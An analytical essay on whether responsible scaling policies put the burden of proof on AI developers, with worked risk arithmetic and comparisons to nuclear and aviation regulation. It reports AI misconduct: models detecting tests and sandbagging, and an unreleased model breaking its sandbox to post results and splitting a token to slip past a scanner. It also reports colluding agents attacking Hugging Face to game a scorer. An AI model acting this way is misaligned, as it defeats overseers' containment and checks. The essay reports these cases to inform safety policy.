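# The burden-of-proof critique of responsible scaling policies

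## What scaling policies require, and the argument that they put the burden in the wrong place

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a published document in which an AI developer sets out the stronger safeguards it will adopt as its models gain dangerous abilities. In the first RSPs, from 2023, developers also promised to pause if their safeguards fell behind. Otherwise, they could keep building more capable models as long as their own tests showed no sign of danger. The burden-of-proof critique is that a developer should instead have to show that a system is acceptably safe before proceeding.

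The idea of an RSP came largely from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities and was later renamed METR. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published in September 2023, lists what a good policy should cover: the observations that would indicate further scaling is unsafe, the protective measures in force, the tests that give early warning, the response if the dangers exceed what those measures can handle, and a way for outsiders to check that the company follows the policy. METR hoped to win over both people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it too early to worry. If the tests were accurate enough, developers would halt when they saw dangerous capabilities and continue otherwise.

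### How Anthropic's first policy worked

Anthropic (2023) put the first RSP into effect on 19 September 2023. It covered only catastrophes that an AI model directly causes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. ASL-1 was for models that obviously pose no catastrophic risk, such as a program that only plays chess. Anthropic placed its own Claude 2 at ASL-2 because the model showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but added little to what a search engine offered.

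A model reached ASL-3 by crossing a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards. It crossed the threshold if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance with biological weapons, or showed early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic set the threshold for self-copying at a 50 percent success rate on a list of test tasks. The company promised that before training an ASL-3 model, it would have security good enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained network. It also promised to deploy such a model only after world-class experts had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it. It did not define ASL-4 but promised to do so before training any ASL-3 model.

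All this depended on noticing a threshold before crossing it. Anthropic committed to testing its models after every fourfold rise in "effective compute", roughly the computing power that a developer would have needed to reach the same ability without better training methods, and every three months, to catch gains from new tools and fine-tuning. It aimed to design the tests to give a warning with a sixfold margin below the level of real concern. Suppose the warning level is an effective compute of *C*, and real danger begins at 6*C*. A model tested just short of *C* passes. The next test, just short of 4*C*, gives the warning with a factor of 1.5 remaining before the danger level.

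If the alarm went off before the next level's security was ready, Anthropic would pause training and study whether the alarm was real. It could then replace a test that had proved too cautious and resume, or wait until the security was in place. If the model had already crossed the real threshold, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. The one exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, when Anthropic could imagine loosening the rules in consultation with governments.

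Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the unconditional pause. It separated the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic would not commit to follow alone. Anthropic cited heightened competition and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

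### Burden, standard and default

Whoever carries the burden of proof must produce the evidence, and loses the decision if it falls short. The standard of proof is how strong that evidence must be. The default is the outcome when the evidence is inconclusive, and it goes against whoever carries the burden. In a criminal trial, the prosecution carries the burden and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so a doubtful case ends in acquittal. In an ordinary civil suit, the claimant carries the burden but only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, so the standard can change without shifting the burden to the other side.

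An AI developer could follow the rule "continue unless tests find danger" or the rule "stop unless the developer shows safety". The two rules give the same result whenever the evidence is clear. A model that can walk a novice through building a biological weapon fails under both, and a chess program passes under both. When test results are inconclusive, the first rule lets the developer continue and the second requires it to stop.

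Some invented numbers make the difference concrete. Before any testing, experts put the chance that a new model could give significant help with a biological weapon at 10 percent. The available test catches that ability 80 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm. The developer runs it and finds nothing. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model has the ability anyway is now

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.20}{0.10 \times 0.20 + 0.90} \approx 2.2\%.$$

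Under "continue unless tests find danger", the developer goes ahead because the test found no danger. Under "stop unless the developer shows safety", with a maximum acceptable risk of 1 percent, the developer has to stop, even with the same model and test result. To go ahead, it would need a test that catches the dangerous ability about 91 percent of the time, or safeguards that hold even if the model has that ability.

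Real results can be less clear than this. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But the tests are not strong evidence that the risk is high, and the results of a long laboratory trial were also ambiguous. A company that strictly followed "continue unless tests find danger" could have kept its old safeguards. Anthropic instead applied the stricter ASL-3 safeguards, as if its models had crossed the threshold. This was the cautious choice, but it was possible only because Anthropic had managed to build those safeguards. Where adequate safeguards do not yet exist, a developer with an ambiguous result has to either stop or continue, so it matters a great deal which is the default.

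### The critique

The argument slightly predates the policies. In April 2023 Akash Wasil, in *Reframing the burden of proof*, objected to the view, then current among people who worked on model testing, that companies should be free to deploy a model as long as outside evaluators could find nothing wrong with it. In October Simeon Campos, who had spent some months studying safety standards in dangerous industries, made a similar argument against RSPs themselves in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023). *Affirmative safety* (2024) gave a more scholarly version, starting from the observation that in high-risk industries with mature risk management the burden already lies on the developer or manufacturer.

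1. The possible harm is catastrophic, and it falls on people who never agreed to bear it.
2. The developer knows the system better than anyone else and has the most means to study it.
3. Passing a test for danger does not show that the remaining risk is acceptable.
4. So the developer should have to show that the risk is acceptable before it proceeds, and should not proceed if it cannot.

Wasil weighed the permanent destruction or disempowerment of humanity against the benefit of having safe AI a few years or decades sooner. The point about consent is closer to Campos's argument that people whose lives an activity endangers should know how large the risk is and what it is for, and that a company should not decide on its own to raise catastrophic risk for everybody. Opponents can answer that delay also harms people. Drug regulators are often criticized for keeping good medicines from patients,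 and requiring proof of safety for every invention would have blocked many past ones. This answer has some force against a general rule for new technology, but less against a rule for AI in particular, provided somebody has first given good reason to think that AI could do damage on this scale. On this view, critics must first show that the technology is plausibly dangerous, and the burden then shifts to developers to show that a particular system is not. Anthropic can hardly dispute that AI is plausibly dangerous, since it wrote a policy that included plans for a pause.

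The developer's superior knowledge is a good reason to make it produce the evidence, but not a good reason to let it judge that evidence, because the company that knows the most also gains the most from a favourable verdict. Wasil expected independent auditors to have less money, expertise and access to the newest models than the companies they audit. He pointed to the US Food and Drug Administration, which makes drug companies run the trials rather than looking for harm itself. But he wanted a government or government-approved body to review what the companies submit. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, the company ran the tests and also decided whether a test that raised an alarm had been too cautious, though any resulting change to the policy needed its board's approval.

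The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which Campos developed in detail. He objects that RSPs set capability thresholds without risk thresholds. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, while a risk threshold is the highest acceptable probability of a stated harm. One of his examples is a 0.1 percent chance of killing more than 1 percent of humanity. ARC Evals had offered a sample limit: a model that would let most people with any life sciences degree match a PhD specialist at developing a biological weapon. Campos asked why the limit was set at "most", and whether it would be fine if only a tenth of them could. Without a figure for acceptable risk, no one can answer that question or argue that a model just under the limit is safe enough.

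Campos found the same gap in Anthropic's wording. The 2023 policy described an ASL-3 model as "unlikely" to survive on its own in the outside world. He pointed out that it matters enormously whether that means one chance in ten, one in a hundred or one in a thousand, and he doubted that Anthropic's staff could demonstrate anything below one in a thousand. He also asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew for the annual probability that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, and reported answers above 1 percent and as high as 5 percent. This informal poll is weak evidence about the true risk, but it does show that informed people could read the same safety level and arrive at figures that no ordinary regulator would accept, and nothing in the policy ruled those figures out. *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of Anthropic's policy with British government guidance by the think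 tank IAPS, likewise puts verifiable risk thresholds among its top recommendations.

Campos wanted developers to start from ordinary risk management: decide how much risk is acceptable, look systematically for everything that could go wrong, estimate each risk, and reduce it until it is below the acceptable level. They would then use capability evaluations, the tests of what a model can do, to monitor risks they had already estimated. He wrote, "Inability to show that risks are below acceptable levels is a failure." He also attacked what he called the white knight clause, METR's suggestion that a developer might keep scaling if it judged the risk from less careful rivals to be unacceptably high, as long as it admitted openly that its own scaling was no longer safe. Campos replied that every company thinks it is one of the careful ones. He granted that Anthropic's emergency exception was a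 weaker version of the clause.

### Whether the policies already carry the burden

Defenders of RSPs reply that a good policy already puts the burden on the developer, who has to make a safety argument before each risky step. Under Anthropic's first policy, the argument was that the model had tested at ASL-2 and so was probably safe. That argument will fail one day, perhaps because a model learns to hide its abilities or because abilities jump between tests. Until then, it is an argument for safety that the company has to produce. The second version of the policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), lends this reading some support. In it, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm "unless" it had safeguards that would keep the risk below acceptable levels.

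The reply is half right, because Anthropic did take on the duty to produce evidence, which is more than Wasil had found in the spring of 2023. However, it only partly accepted that insufficient evidence should count against it. The word "unless" applies to models capable of catastrophic harm, and the company uses its own tests to identify those models. Anthropic had to show that its safeguards worked for models above the threshold, but a model could go ahead without that evidence if the tests had not found a dangerous capability. The early-warning margin reduces this problem, since a borderline result counts against the developer, but a test that misses the capability altogether still counts in the developer's favour.

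Whether that matters in practice depends on how good the tests are. If they would almost certainly catch a dangerous ability, finding none is strong evidence of low risk, and "we tested and it is below the threshold" meets the burden. In the invented example above, a test that catches 91 percent of dangerous models is good enough, but one that catches 80 percent is not. That result depends on the example's stipulated acceptable risk of 1 percent, and the 2023 policy had no such figure. An RSP could therefore carry the full burden if it added a risk threshold and explained how strongly a passed test indicates low risk.

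### Whether the demand amounts to a ban

A different objection to Wasil's proposal, raised from the start, is that nobody knows what a proof of safety for an advanced AI model would look like. A law that strictly required one would therefore stop AI development altogether. A looser law might be no better, because companies would file thousands of pages with a government bureau, or prove something narrow and easy that has little to do with catastrophe. The fast.ai essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) makes a broader version of this point against proposals to regulate general-purpose models, arguing that no one can ensure that a general-purpose device, such as a computer or a pen, will never cause harm.

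Some defenders of RSPs accept the factual premise. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said that careful engineers could already test reliably whether a model *could* do something dangerous, but that nobody yet knew how to test whether it *would*. That explains why RSPs test for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's 2023 policy similarly acknowledged that higher safety levels might require affirmative evidence of a model's safety, "which is generally not possible today".

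The objection succeeds against a very high standard of proof, such as the "beyond a reasonable doubt" test that Wasil suggested in his post. One of his examples of adequate evidence was an almost complete understanding of how a model reaches its decisions, which nobody had in 2023. The objection is much weaker against Campos's version, in which the developer has to show only that risk is below an acceptable level. A pen passes that test even though people have hurt each other with pens, and so does the chess program at ASL-1. The rule would therefore forbid only systems for which the developer cannot show this, and their number depends on the level of risk that society accepts and on the state of the science.

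For the most advanced models the answer might still be "all of them", at least for a time, and some people who helped promote RSPs would have welcomed that. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and married to Anthropic's president, wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that if everyone shared his views there would be a global pause until it was clear how to go somewhat further with negligible catastrophic risk. He thought that pauses and small steps might alternate for decades. This is the same default the critics want, with a demanding standard for going ahead. Karnofsky backed RSPs as a compromise with people who did not share his estimate of the danger.

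The two replies also conflict at the same standard of proof, so a defender can use either one but not both. If "we tested and it is below the threshold" is enough to show safety, then developers can show safety, and requiring them to do so does not ban their work. If it is not enough, then RSPs do not yet carry the burden.

### Christiano's defence

In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Christiano agreed with critics that developers were not ready to handle very powerful systems, and that in an ideal world the safest course would be to pause immediately. But he thought the risk was then low enough that a company could defensibly continue if it had a good enough plan for detecting and responding to increasing risk. He estimated that very good RSPs, implemented well, might cut the risk tenfold. That estimate rests on his expectation that strong signs of dangerous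 capability will probably appear before a catastrophe, and it assumes policies backed by international regulation rather than voluntary promises by a few companies. His main worry was that developers would fail to adopt good policies or to follow them.

Even a tenfold cut would leave a lot of risk, and Christiano thought it fair to complain that private companies running a 1 percent risk of extinction are not being "responsible". He also thought voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation. METR took the same position, and in October 2023 it edited its page after readers worried that it was offering RSPs as a replacement for law.

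The remaining disagreement between Christiano and the critics was largely about politics. He expected RSPs to make good regulation easier, because a concrete promise gives outsiders something specific to criticize, unlike a vague assurance that the company will be careful. The critics feared that governments would copy the policies into law, including where they place the burden of proof. Campos thought that legislators would struggle to tell an ambitious RSP from a weak one, since neither quantified the risk. Christiano was right at least that legislation would follow. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that by early 2026, company frameworks of this kind had served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But a law can require a developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk without settling whether development may continue when the evidence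 is inconclusive.

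## Whether tests can reveal danger in time

A capability evaluation can miss a dangerous model or flag a safe one, and both kinds of error affect how reassuring a clean result is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 percent of new models are dangerous, and that a test flags 80 percent of the dangerous ones and 10 percent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous. The test flags 40 of them and misses 10. Of the 950 safe models, it flags 95 and clears 855. The chance that a model with a clean result is dangerous is then

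$$\frac{10}{10+855}\approx 1.2\%.$$

The test has cut the risk by more than three quarters, but the remaining risk is still more than ten times too high if the highest acceptable probability is 0.1 percent. To reach 0.1 percent with the same rate of false alarms, the test would have to miss no more than about 1.7 percent of dangerous models. If dangerous models never trigger the test, all 50 pass along with the 855 safe ones, and the chance of danger after a clean result is 5.5 percent, slightly higher than before the test.

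The miss rate matters most here and is the hardest number to determine. Measuring it directly would require many models already known to be dangerous, so developers have to estimate it from weaker models or artificial cases and hope the estimate carries over. Even a test with a low miss rate can come too late to be useful.

### Abilities that appear between tests

The first RSPs relied on frequent testing with a margin for error, which works if abilities grow gradually enough for a test to catch them before they become dangerous. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much sharper change. The institute, a UK government body that tests advanced models, built Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network so far, and did not plant a way in. OpenAI's models had to break in without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed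 every time. The later GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

The institute had spent five months building the network and expected it to stay difficult for much longer. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 to break in, and GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and $168.

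Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several limits of the test. The institute switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the models. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error gave the models more internal access than the institute intended, similar to that of an attacker who already had a foothold, though they still had no login details. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing power or different prompts.

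That last point matters for whether the ability really jumped. Breaking into a network takes a long chain of steps, and a pass-or-fail score can turn a modest improvement at each step into a leap. Suppose an attack takes 30 steps and any failure ends it. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time finishes about 4 percent of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes about 74 percent. (Real attacks are more forgiving, since a model can try again.)

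Tests of single skills show a different pattern for the same two models. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the outside security evaluator Irregular, average success at simulated network attacks rose only from 94 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Success at finding and exploiting software flaws rose from 85 to 100 percent, and at evading detection from 51 to 52 percent. Scores on the first two tests were already too high to rise much further, and Zero Energy was too hard to show any progress until a model could do the whole job.

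A developer would want tests of intermediate difficulty, and to some extent they existed. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had become the first to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network with a planted route in. Anyone following both tests therefore had some warning, though only months of it. That might be enough time to tighten access to a model, but it might not be enough to invent a new safeguard.

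### Models that recognize tests or fail them on purpose

A model that can tell when it is being tested could behave differently in the test than in ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each of the three commercial families the newest model did best. Because the models were asked directly, these scores do not measure how often models wonder unprompted whether they are being tested, or whether they act on the answer.

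A model that recognizes a capability evaluation undermines it only if the model then underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators could detect it. One team trained two models to hide some of their abilities and three decoys to show odd but harmless behaviors. A second team, which did not know which was which, classified only one of the five correctly. Once it could also train the models, it classified two correctly, still below the average of two and a half expected from coin tosses.

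The study also found that training a sandbagging model on just one correct answer from the test brought out its full ability. This did not reliably identify the sandbaggers, because the same training sometimes improved the harmless models too. But it still helps developers applying a capability threshold, who mainly need to know what the model can do and do not have to prove that it was hiding anything.

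It is unclear how widely this remedy applies. Taylor and colleagues' first team had directly trained models to underperform, and a model that sandbagged in pursuit of its own goals might be harder to correct. The tasks also had clear right answers, which a plan for a novel weapon may not have. With only ten models across a trial and the main contest, Taylor and colleagues could not estimate how often sandbagging would escape detection, so nobody can yet put a reliable miss rate into a calculation like the one above.

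Models' ability to recognize tests is a more direct problem for tests of what a model *would* do, because a dangerous model that recognizes the test can behave as well as a safe one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend). The model had mentioned the possibility of a test so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. The lack of an assessment would stop a developer only if the developer had the burden of proving the model safe.

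### Harm before the release decision

In 2026, OpenAI had two incidents involving models it had not yet released. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on 20 July 2026, describes the first. The company had let some staff use a new model that could work on a problem for very long periods, and the model did things that OpenAI's existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed.

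On one task, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The instructions for the public project it was working on said to submit results to GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to keep it offline, and then submitted the results to GitHub. Earlier models had given up instead. In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using a login token, so the model split the token in two and reassembled it later, which hid it from the scanner.

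OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that checks whole tasks rather than single actions. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It argues that no fixed set of tests can cover everything a model might do, so a developer should start with limited, monitored use and be ready to scale it back.

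This is a reasonable way to learn about mistakes that do little harm and can be reversed. But even the GitHub submission could not be fully reversed. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own submissions. That did no harm, but the same sequence with something dangerous could.

The second incident was a serious break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it to an evaluation called ExploitGym, in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) attack software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran the evaluation with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to learn what the models could do. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release.

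Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal software store. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many of the agents' tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so they did not examine earlier signs of trouble during training.

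There had been such signs. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and gaining forbidden internet access, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what it meant, and the evaluations resumed. By 11 July agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI received its own alert on 19 July and connected it to the intrusion the next day. OpenAI had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but was not using it on these evaluations. The company later found that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

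The capability evaluation caused the damage in this case, so a rule that applied only to release decisions would have come too late. This supports placing the burden of proof earlier, before risky training and testing begin. Meeting the burden at that stage is also harder, because the developer would have to show that its containment will hold against a model whose abilities it has not yet measured. OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand, but the agents got out by combining flaws that nobody knew about.

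OpenAI has since tightened its rules for training and says that GPT-6 Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use. It also turned the hardest ExploitGym tasks into a trap, to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems again. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 percent of these tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but it would be stronger evidence if OpenAI could show that the model had not recognized the trap.

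### Results that settle nothing

Anthropic found its thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected, and it calls its inconclusive evidence on biological weapons a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so these tests no longer help separate dangerous models from safe ones. In the invented example, if a test flags every dangerous model but also 90 percent of safe ones, a flagged model has about a 5.5 percent chance of being dangerous, barely more than the 5 percent chance before the test.

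Slower and more realistic studies should provide stronger evidence. But Anthropic's long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, and the company says one reason is that more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

At the pace of recent releases, slow trials are better at establishing danger than safety. If a trial shows that last year's model gives significant help with a biological weapon, the developer can assume that a stronger successor does too, but if it finds no significant help, the successor might still provide it. A developer that had to show safety, with only such trials to measure capability, would need to release models less often or show that its safeguards work whatever the model can do.

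The ambiguity also weakened Anthropic's case to governments and other companies. The company had hoped to use a crossed threshold as evidence when urging them to act, but it was not sure that its own models had crossed one.

### Whether acting on doubt shifts the burden

Defenders of RSPs can accept much of this and still argue that a good policy requires action before danger is proven. A safety buffer, like the sixfold margin in Anthropic's first policy, lowers the miss rate but causes more false alarms. Suppose the more cautious test misses only 1 percent of dangerous models but flags 40 percent of safe ones. A model that passes then has about a 0.09 percent chance of being dangerous, which meets the strict 0.1 percent limit. But the test flags about 430 of the 1,000 models, and 380 of those are safe.

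The defenders are right that testing can in principle meet a demanding standard, if the developer is willing to treat many safe models as dangerous. A buffer works best against noisy measurements and gradual growth in ability. It helps less if a model also hides its ability on the easier tasks, and it doesn't protect against harm that happens during the test.

Companies have added safeguards without being sure they were needed. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. They included classifiers, which are programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it could introduce these safeguards alone and at a reasonable cost.

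It doubts that this will stay true at higher levels. It cites a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, its reasons included the ambiguity of its tests, the political climate and the difficulty of meeting the highest requirements alone. Uncertainty about the tests had led it to add practical safeguards in 2025, but the same uncertainty later helped persuade it to loosen its commitments to impractical ones.

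OpenAI's handling of Astra is the strongest example for the defence. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, its version of an RSP, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra, which was still in development. The company paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including in training and evaluation.

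OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in some training and a longer hold on the largest planned run. The doubt about Astra was one reason for these steps. Another was the Hugging Face break-in, which had just shown that the company's containment was inadequate.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, before release. Astra had scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. On this test, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control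 of a hardened operating system.

Irregular, by contrast, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, though it agreed that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. This disagreement could have delayed the safeguards if OpenAI had waited for evidence that everyone found convincing. OpenAI instead acted when it could no longer rule out the danger, so the stricter controls were in place more than three weeks before it confirmed the rating.

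A rule of this kind shifts part of the burden to the developer. Once there is serious doubt about a model's abilities, a developer that gets an inconclusive result has to add safeguards or stop. But the rule has no effect until something raises that doubt. In the opening example, the ten dangerous models with clean results would go ahead as before, including any that had successfully sandbagged the tests.

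The developer also still decides what is enough to resolve the doubt. When OpenAI tested Astra against attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that the refusals and its further safeguards together reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. But a refusal rate does not translate into a probability of catastrophe, and OpenAI's announcement gave no risk threshold that outsiders could use to check this conclusion.

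Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) goes further in its recommendations for the whole industry. They call for a developer to make "a strong argument" that its AI systems will not commit sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely, even when this risk is only plausible. At that stage, though, the argument may rest heavily on what the model cannot do, which a developer would normally establish with capability evaluations. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation but does not guarantee it, partly because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

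## What nuclear and aviation regulators require, and whether AI is comparable

Nuclear power and aviation are the critics' main examples of industries where the developer carries the burden of proof, though Wasil's first model was drug approval. The regulators' documents confirm that applicants in both industries carry this burden. But the numbers that critics quote matter less in the regulators' decisions than the critics suggest, especially for reactors.

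### What a reactor applicant must show

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors. Under the NRC's *§ 2.325 Burden of proof*, the applicant carries the burden in its proceedings unless the presiding officer orders otherwise. The safety standard, set by the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, is "adequate protection" of public health and safety, which the Act does not define. According to the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the commission judges adequate protection separately for each combination of plant and site, and presumes that a plant meets the standard if it complies with the regulations. The regulations require conservative engineering, emergency plans and "defence in depth", which means several layers of protection, so that one failure does not lead straight to a release of radiation.

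An applicant for a new reactor design must also describe its probabilistic risk assessment, an estimate of what could go wrong, how often, and with what consequences. According to the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, analysts start with an initiating event, such as a break in a pipe that carries cooling water to the core, and estimate its frequency. They then use an event tree to trace the paths from that event to recovery or core damage, depending on which safety systems work and what the operators do. For each safety system, a fault tree shows which smaller failures could disable it.

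As an illustration, take a pipe that breaks once in 1,000 years and two backup pumps, either of which can keep the core cool. Each pump fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000, and this sequence damages the core once in 10 million years. Now add a 1 in 1,000 chance that a single maintenance error disables both pumps. The frequency per year becomes roughly

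$$10^{-3}\times\left(10^{-4}+10^{-3}\right)=1.1\times10^{-6},$$

which is 11 times higher. Adding up all the sequences that end in core damage gives the core damage frequency. Further stages estimate how often radioactivity would escape and what it would do to people and land nearby.

Some inputs to a nuclear risk assessment can be measured, because pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to calculate a rate. The final risk estimate is harder to check because accidents are too rare to provide statistics for comparison. The NRC acknowledges that no practical method can guarantee finding every important scenario, and it never bases a decision on these assessments alone. In an older critique, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, complained that the NRC required the assessments without setting minimum standards for them, and that the results were too optimistic. The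 NRC has since published guidance on what makes an assessment technically acceptable.

### Two figures that are easy to misread

In 1986 the NRC adopted the goal that nuclear plants should add no significant risk to individuals' life and health, and it set two numerical objectives for meeting that goal. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes.

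*Affirmative safety* states in its main text that nuclear plants must keep the risk of fatalities below 0.1 percent, and explains only in a footnote that this is a share of the other risks people face, not the probability of an accident. Industry guidance that the NRC endorses for advanced reactors sets the objective for the risk of prompt death at five in 10 million per year. A 0.1 percent annual chance of death would be 2,000 times that.

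The other figure is a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year of reactor operation. *Affirmative safety* says that reactor designs "must show" this. But in 1990 the NRC called it a "very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging its own regulations, and decided that risk estimates were still too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements. The NRC uses the benchmark to help decide, for example, whether a proposed rule would make existing plants substantially safer. If 100 reactors were exactly at the benchmark, they would have one core damage accident per century on average. A companion goal is for containment to fail in no more than a tenth of such accidents.

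### What an aircraft manufacturer must show

Before airlines can fly a new model of airliner, the manufacturer needs a type certificate, the regulator's approval of the design. It has to identify how the aircraft's systems could fail, classify each failure by severity, and show that the more severe a failure is, the less likely it is. A failure condition that could destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable". *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, adds that no single failure should prevent a safe flight and landing. The manufacturer must also assume that further failures will follow on the same flight, unless it can show that the combination is extremely improbable.

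European guidance, reproduced by the training firm Sassofia (2024), defines such a failure as one that nobody expects to happen in the operating life of all aircraft of one type. The usual limit is a probability of one in a billion per flight hour. The current US guidance, the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, still covers how to calculate an average probability per flight hour and how to justify the assumptions and data behind it.

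Regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure from the accident record. According to Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, airliners in the 1970s had about four accidents per million flight hours, and about a tenth of these involved aircraft systems. Regulators set a target of less than one system-related accident per 10 million hours, down from about four. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each can have a probability of at most one in a billion per hour to meet that target, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness.

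No manufacturer could confirm by test flights that an aircraft meets this limit, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years, so aircraft engineers, like reactor engineers, have to combine the failure rates of parts. The limit also doesn't rule out accidents. If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly for 60,000 hours, a single failure condition at the limit would cause 0.06 accidents on average over the life of the fleet, but 100 such conditions would cause six.

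### Carrying the rule over to AI

Wasil wrote *Affirmative safety* with Joshua Clymer, David Krueger, Emily Dardaman, Simeon Campos and Evan Murphy. The paper proposes that regulators choose the categories of risk and set a threshold for each. A developer would have to show that its development and deployment practices keep every risk below the threshold. The paper's illustrative thresholds are 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons, the same for widespread loss of control over AI systems, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock from automation.

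Unlike nuclear and aviation figures, these figures do not specify a period or a unit of activity. If a limit of 1 in 100,000 applied to each new model, and developers released 100 models a year, the combined risk could approach 1 in 1,000 a year. A regulator would have to decide whether the limit applied to a model, a company or the whole industry.

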